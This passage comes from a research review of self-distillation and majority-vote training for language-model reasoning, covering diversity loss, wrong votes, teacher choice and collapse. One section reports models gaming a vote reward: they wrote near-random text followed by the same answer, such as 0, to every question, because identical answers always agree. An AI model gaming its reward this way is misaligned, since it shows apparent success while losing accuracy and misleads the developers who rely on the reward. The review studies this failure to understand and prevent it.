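The toy model shows the direction of change but not a realistic speed, because it treats one problem in isolation, assumes that training reaches its optimum in every round, and uses a fixed, invented value for the effect of a sibling. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a somewhat richer simulation with 100 possible actions, of which two separate groups earned a reward. They varied the strength of a penalty for drifting. Self-distillation ended up in whichever group the initial model slightly preferred at every strength they tried, while GRPO kept both groups as long as there was some penalty.

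### Variety on graphs and science questions

To measure variety directly, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs described in text. Four chains of nodes lead from a starting point, each containing words from one category, such as birds or fruits. Two chains end at the target and two at decoys. Some valid paths in the training graphs had 11 nodes and others 15, so a model could do well by relying on the easy routes. The number of categories that appear across 64 answers shows how many different routes the model tries.

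Self-distillation with a correct sibling had good pass@1 on new graphs of the same kind and the best pass@1 on larger ones. But drawing more samples hardly helped, and the self-distilled model's answers covered fewer categories than GRPO's. In a harder test, the chains leading to one of the two targets were cut, which left fewer valid routes, and the self-distilled model solved almost none of these graphs.

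The experiments on the four science subjects used the setup of Hübotter and colleagues, with results averaged over three runs. One version of self-distillation used a single sibling. Another scored each rollout separately against up to three siblings and averaged the losses.

| | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo3-7B, pass@1 | Olmo3-7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 84.0 |
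| One sibling | 72.7 | 78.7 | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Three siblings | 73.4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 75.3 |

The two rows of Qwen3-8B results that Robert and Qader present as the effect of self-distillation come from two differently trained models, not from one model before and after training. The model trained with GRPO scored 71.9, with a pass@16 of 83.6, and the three-sibling version scored 73.4, with a pass@16 of 78.5. The lower pass@16 shows that self-distillation leaves less variety than GRPO does, but it does not show that self-distillation reduced the number of problems the original model could solve.

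The gap also varies by subject. On biology, Olmo self-distilled with one sibling had a pass@1 of 53.4% and a pass@16 of 56.4%, so 15 extra attempts added only 3 points. Olmo trained with GRPO had a pass@1 of 50.2% and a pass@16 of 80.9%. On materials science, however, the self-distilled model had the higher pass@16, at 84.1% against 79.6% for GRPO.

These questions have four options, so random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%. Part of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from less consistent guessing rather than a wider range of sound methods. The graph results don't have this problem, since a model is very unlikely to guess a valid path of 11 or more nodes.

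Token entropy is a poor substitute for these tests, because a model can vary its wording widely and still choose the same option every time. On the science questions, the self-distilled model had higher token entropy than the GRPO model but lower pass@16.

### Attempts to keep rare approaches alive

Using three siblings instead of one left pass@16 almost unchanged. This fits the derivation, since three siblings drawn from the same model still mostly use its common approach.

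Robert and Qader conclude that demonstrations must be diverse as well as correct. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested on the graph task whether more diverse demonstrations from outside would make students' answers more varied. They collected correct paths from models trained with a bonus for variety, assembled sets with different levels of diversity, and gave these to the self-teacher in place of sibling rollouts. The students did well on familiar graphs, but their own variety stayed low with every set.

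The toy model does not predict this narrowing. If half the demonstrations used each approach, their effects would cancel and the 70:30 split would remain. Some of the narrowing must therefore have another cause. For example, the self-teacher might respond less strongly to demonstrations of an unfamiliar approach, or the reverse-KL loss might concentrate the model on one approach even when the self-teacher supports several.

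Rewarding variety directly worked better in GRPO. The bonus depended on how many other rollouts in the group used entirely different categories. It substantially increased the range of routes and improved results on the harder graphs, where varied routes matter most. Such a bonus requires a way to recognise different approaches, which is easy with labelled nodes but much harder with mathematical arguments.

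Other remedies change how much weight each token gets in training. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) tested one such method. On AIME problems, the method's advantage over ordinary on-policy distillation grew from about 2 points at pass@1 to 4 or 5 points at pass@8 and pass@16. On a set of basic programming tasks, ordinary distillation raised pass@1 from 64.6% to 69.5% but lowered pass@16 from 73.5% to 72.9%. The new method raised both, to 71.6% and 73.8%, so the student gained accuracy without losing coverage. However, the teacher was a separate model, which does not share the student's preferences as a self-teacher does.

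Robert and Qader describe a related approach that adds forward KL only at positions where the teacher is uncertain. These are often the points where several continuations make sense. The addition increases computation per step by about 4.5%.

### When the vote picks a wrong answer

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single prompt, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder form of this effect in Qwen2.5-7B trained on AIME 2024. Agreement among the rollouts rose much faster with voted labels than with the answer key, without a matching improvement in accuracy.

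The most detailed evidence on sibling teaching comes from 1,493 cases that Gkountouras and colleagues pooled from their CANON experiments. The full breakdown separates the cases in which a wrong answer had at least half the votes.

| Consensus answer before training | Cases | Change in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with less than half the votes | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, with at least half | 875 | +4.3 points |
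| Wrong, with less than half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, with at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

As expected, the method helps most when the model can produce the right answer but does so inconsistently, and it does harm when the model is confidently wrong. Confident errors made up less than 3% of the cases, so the overall effect was strongly positive.

The loss of 3.0 points may understate how much those errors were reinforced, because accuracy was already low. If 70% of the rollouts give the same wrong answer, 5% are right, and the rest give various other wrong answers, accuracy would drop by only 5 points if every rollout came to give the most common answer. A drop of 3 points would mean that more than half of the correct answers had disappeared. Accuracy also stays the same when a common wrong answer replaces other wrong answers, although the error is then harder to correct. The change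 in the share of rollouts that give the common wrong answer would measure the reinforcement better.

Confident errors may also be more common with other tasks or models, since the cases come from contest mathematics and multiple-choice science, with models for which voting already worked fairly well.

U-OPSD has a particular weakness here because it trains only on rollouts that disagree with the majority vote. When the vote is wrong, the method may try to change any of the correct rollouts, and it does not train on those that share the majority's error. If all eight rollouts come to agree on the wrong answer, U-OPSD stops training on the problem and can no longer correct the error. Li and colleagues did not test the effect of deliberately corrupted votes.

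Several methods try to catch unreliable votes before training reinforces them. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which monitors the distribution of votes for signs that correct answers are disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. On the AMC questions, Gkountouras and colleagues measured scores of 70.5% with TTRL-Guard and 70.3% with the plain vote reward. This was not a full test, because the released code applied only one part of the method in that setting, a reduced weight for unreliable votes. A stricter method that rewards only strong agreement and penalises some unlikely answers reached 71.0%. These differences are too small to show that the safeguards work.

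### Problems the model had never solved

CANON produced correct answers to contest mathematics problems the model had never solved, which should not happen if consensus training only strengthened existing preferences. After training on each benchmark's own questions, pass@32 rose from 85.5% to 90.4% on AMC, from 56.7% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, and from 46.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2025.

Some apparent gains of this kind come from chance. A model will often fail all 32 attempts at a problem it solves once in a hundred tries, and its score on that problem can then only go up. Gkountouras and colleagues controlled for this by sampling the untrained model a second time. It again gave no correct answers to the ten AMC questions it had failed in all 32 attempts. After training, the model answered them correctly 2.5% of the time. With 64 fresh samples per AMC question, the trained model also solved 94.0%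 of the set, compared with 86.7% for the untrained model.

These are real gains in coverage, though 2.5% is far from mastery, and they did not extend to every subject. On GPQA, the model gained 15 questions that it had never solved in 32 attempts and lost 16 that it had sometimes solved, so the number it could solve stayed about the same. Average accuracy still improved, as did the majority vote, which changed from wrong to right 13 times and from right to wrong 8 times.

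The toy model treats each problem separately, so performance on an unsolved problem can never improve. In a real model, all problems share the same weights, so training on one can help with another.

### Why wrong votes can cancel across a batch

A training step adds up the updates from many prompts, all of which change the same weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that, at the batch sizes they studied, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. They argue that a wrong label therefore has little direct influence on the model's answer to its own question, and matters mainly if wrong labels on different questions push the weights in the same direction.

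Unrelated errors add up like steps in a random walk, so over B prompts their combined size grows with √B, while a signal that the prompts share grows with B. Once the shared signal dominates, a batch four times as large halves the relative size of the errors, however many labels are wrong. Errors that share a direction also grow with B, so a larger batch does not reduce their relative size.

Wilson and colleagues measured the updates that majority-vote rewards would produce in five models and compared them with updates based on the answer key. On average, the two pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer-key updates from different prompts were 30 to 60 times more closely aligned with one another than the errors from wrong votes were. They estimated that the vote-based update would still raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of the 76 prompts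 in the first training batch whose majority answer was wrong.

A further test compared random labeling errors with systematic ones. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels did not change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect answers destroyed it.

This is a strong objection to using the toy model to forecast training on many varied problems. It also helps explain why removing wrong votes changed CoDA's scores so little. But the experiments concern vote rewards, not self-teachers. Wilson and colleagues also found that training with the answer key still ended with higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems. They expect votes to fail on widely shared misconceptions, and when training returns to the same prompts so often that errors accumulate. Training repeatedly on the 30 questions of one contest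 comes close to the second condition.

By the same arithmetic, habits may be a greater danger than individual wrong answers. Mistakes on unrelated problems can cancel out, but an informed self-teacher that discourages the word "wait" does so on one problem after another, and the effects add up because they all push in the same direction. A preference for easy routes in the graph task would accumulate in the same way. This would explain how a method can improve accuracy despite many wrong votes and still make the model's reasoning more uniform.

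### Live, slowly updated and frozen teachers

Training can also break down altogether, and the clearest cause is a self-teacher that always shares the student's current weights. The evidence comes from three methods, but no comparison tests every option on the same task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Test | Live teacher | Slowly updated | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Coding, with error messages | 36.1 | 49.3 | 48.8 |
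| CANON | 390 mathematics problems | 0.0 | – | 72.1 |
| U-OPSD | Five mathematics benchmarks | – | 59.5 | 57.1 |

The SDPO figures are the best scores within 90 steps. The live teacher averaged only 29.8% over that period. Hübotter and colleagues favour a teacher that improves along with the student, and in their runs the student overtook the initial self-teacher. But the slowly updated teacher's lead over the frozen one is smaller than the variation between runs.

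CANON with a live teacher collapsed within five steps. Every rollout ran to the length limit without giving an answer, and the training loss fell to zero. A loss of zero normally means that student and teacher agree perfectly. Here it also reflects that no rollout had an answer to count, so there was no consensus to train on. The model could not recover, because that would have required at least one readable answer.

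The loss measures agreement between two versions of the model, so it can be as low for degenerate text as for correct reasoning. If the model repeats one phrase, the next token is easy to predict with or without a sibling in the prompt, so the two versions agree. A frozen teacher makes this less likely because it still assigns low probability to text that was unlikely under the initial model.

U-OPSD gained 2.4 points when its teacher followed the student very slowly. At that setting, 47% of the teacher's weights would still come from the initial model after 150 steps, the full length of the run. The result supports letting the teacher change slightly over a short run. Kim and colleagues found the opposite with SDPO on mathematics, where a slowly updated teacher suppressed hesitation more than a frozen one did.

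A model can still collapse when its teacher is frozen. When Li and colleagues replaced forward KL with reverse KL, U-OPSD's answers grew from an average of 2,700 characters at step 25 to 76,000 at step 75, and then reached the length limit. The model repeated phrases or brackets, and the share of rollouts with a readable answer fell from 99% to 33%. Forward KL avoided this, so preventing collapse in U-OPSD depends on the choice of divergence as well as the choice of teacher.

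### Repeating the whole procedure

CANON normally makes a single pass with a frozen teacher. Gkountouras and colleagues tried further rounds in which the trained model wrote new rollouts, voted on them and became the new frozen teacher. On AMC, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.4% in the second round and fell to 76.4% in the third. When the model had been trained on a larger pool of problems, a second round lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.7% to 38.8%.

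Differences of a point are within the noise, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The fall in coverage is somewhat stronger evidence. With 64 samples per AMC question, the share of questions solved at least once rose from 86.7% before training to 94.0% after one round, then fell to 90.4% after the second, losing about half of the gain.

This reversal is not a collapse, but it suggests that further rounds do not add to the benefit. The practical remedy is to stop after one round. A developer who wants to continue needs labelled problems to check whether the next round has helped, because agreement would rise whether or not it had.

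### Collapse when agreement earns the reward

Longer experiments with vote rewards show a more complete failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an algorithm closely related to GRPO, rewarding each rollout whose answer matched the majority answer. When the model trained on 17,398 contest problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with correct labels kept improving.

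The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This is an optimal strategy under a vote reward, since identical answers always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions, in which two rollouts received full reward for answering 0. One had correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other had found the right formula for an unrelated mechanics problem.

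This outcome is consistent with the argument about cancelling errors. If the model answers 0 to every question, it makes the same error on all prompts, so averaging over a larger batch cannot remove it.

Self-distillation with a voted sibling does not reward agreement directly, and U-OPSD stops training on a problem once the rollouts are unanimous. These differences may protect against this particular strategy, but the existing experiments can't establish that. CANON's main run on AMC lasted about 13 updates and U-OPSD's runs lasted 150, while the vote-reward runs looked healthy for several hundred. Update sizes differ between methods, but a short run without a collapse is still weak evidence that a longer run would avoid one.

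Shafayat and colleagues recommend early stopping, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when accuracy peaks. This works, but it brings outside labels back into a method meant to do without them. *Co-rewarding* (2025) changes the reward instead. One variant compares answers across related versions of a question, and another takes labels from a slowly updated teacher. Majority-vote rewards caused a sharp decline in all three Qwen models the paper tested on a mathematics dataset, and the new method was more stable. Requiring agreement across different wordings makes a misconception less likely to be rewarded, unless the model has the same misconception about every version.

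### How far model-collapse theory applies

Model collapse is what happens when each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one. Robert and Qader summarise the account by Shumailov and colleagues, in which rare but valid outputs disappear first and the model later converges on a narrow range of common ones. This happens because samples are finite, and if a sample omits a rare output, the next generation has no example of it to learn from.

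Sibling teaching has a similar weakness. If 5% of a model's correct answers use a certain approach, a group of eight correct rollouts will contain no example of it 66% of the time, so the self-teacher usually sees something else. The comparison with model collapse is limited, though, because the student starts each step with its existing weights, and an approach missing from one group keeps most of its probability. The resemblance effect that Nicolicioiu and colleagues derived also comes from the training objective, so it would persist even with unlimited samples. Model-collapse theory therefore describes the pattern of loss better than its cause.

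Gerstgrasser and colleagues, whose work Robert and Qader also summarise, responded to the theory by showing that the error stays bounded if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original human data in the training set. Collapse occurs when synthetic data replace the originals. Methods that use reference solutions bring outside data into every step, but only through the self-teacher's prompt. The student never trains on that text directly, so the proof does not apply to these methods.

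The reply is even less reassuring with sibling rollouts, because the model also wrote the solution in the self-teacher's prompt. A frozen teacher preserves what the initial model learned from human text, which may be part of why it is more stable. CANON loses this anchor because it replaces the teacher each round. Showing a reference solution whenever no rollout succeeds, as Zhang, Tan and colleagues did, keeps outside content in the process but requires a dataset of solutions.

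The loss is also hard to detect. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, on its own output for nine generations. In samples of 13,000 words, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the first, which suggests a loss of diversity. But the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same fell by almost half, which suggests a gain, because the model relied less on its most common words. Training on human text could produce the same combination while the model improved, so a developer can't tell from either measure alone whether self-training has started to do damage.
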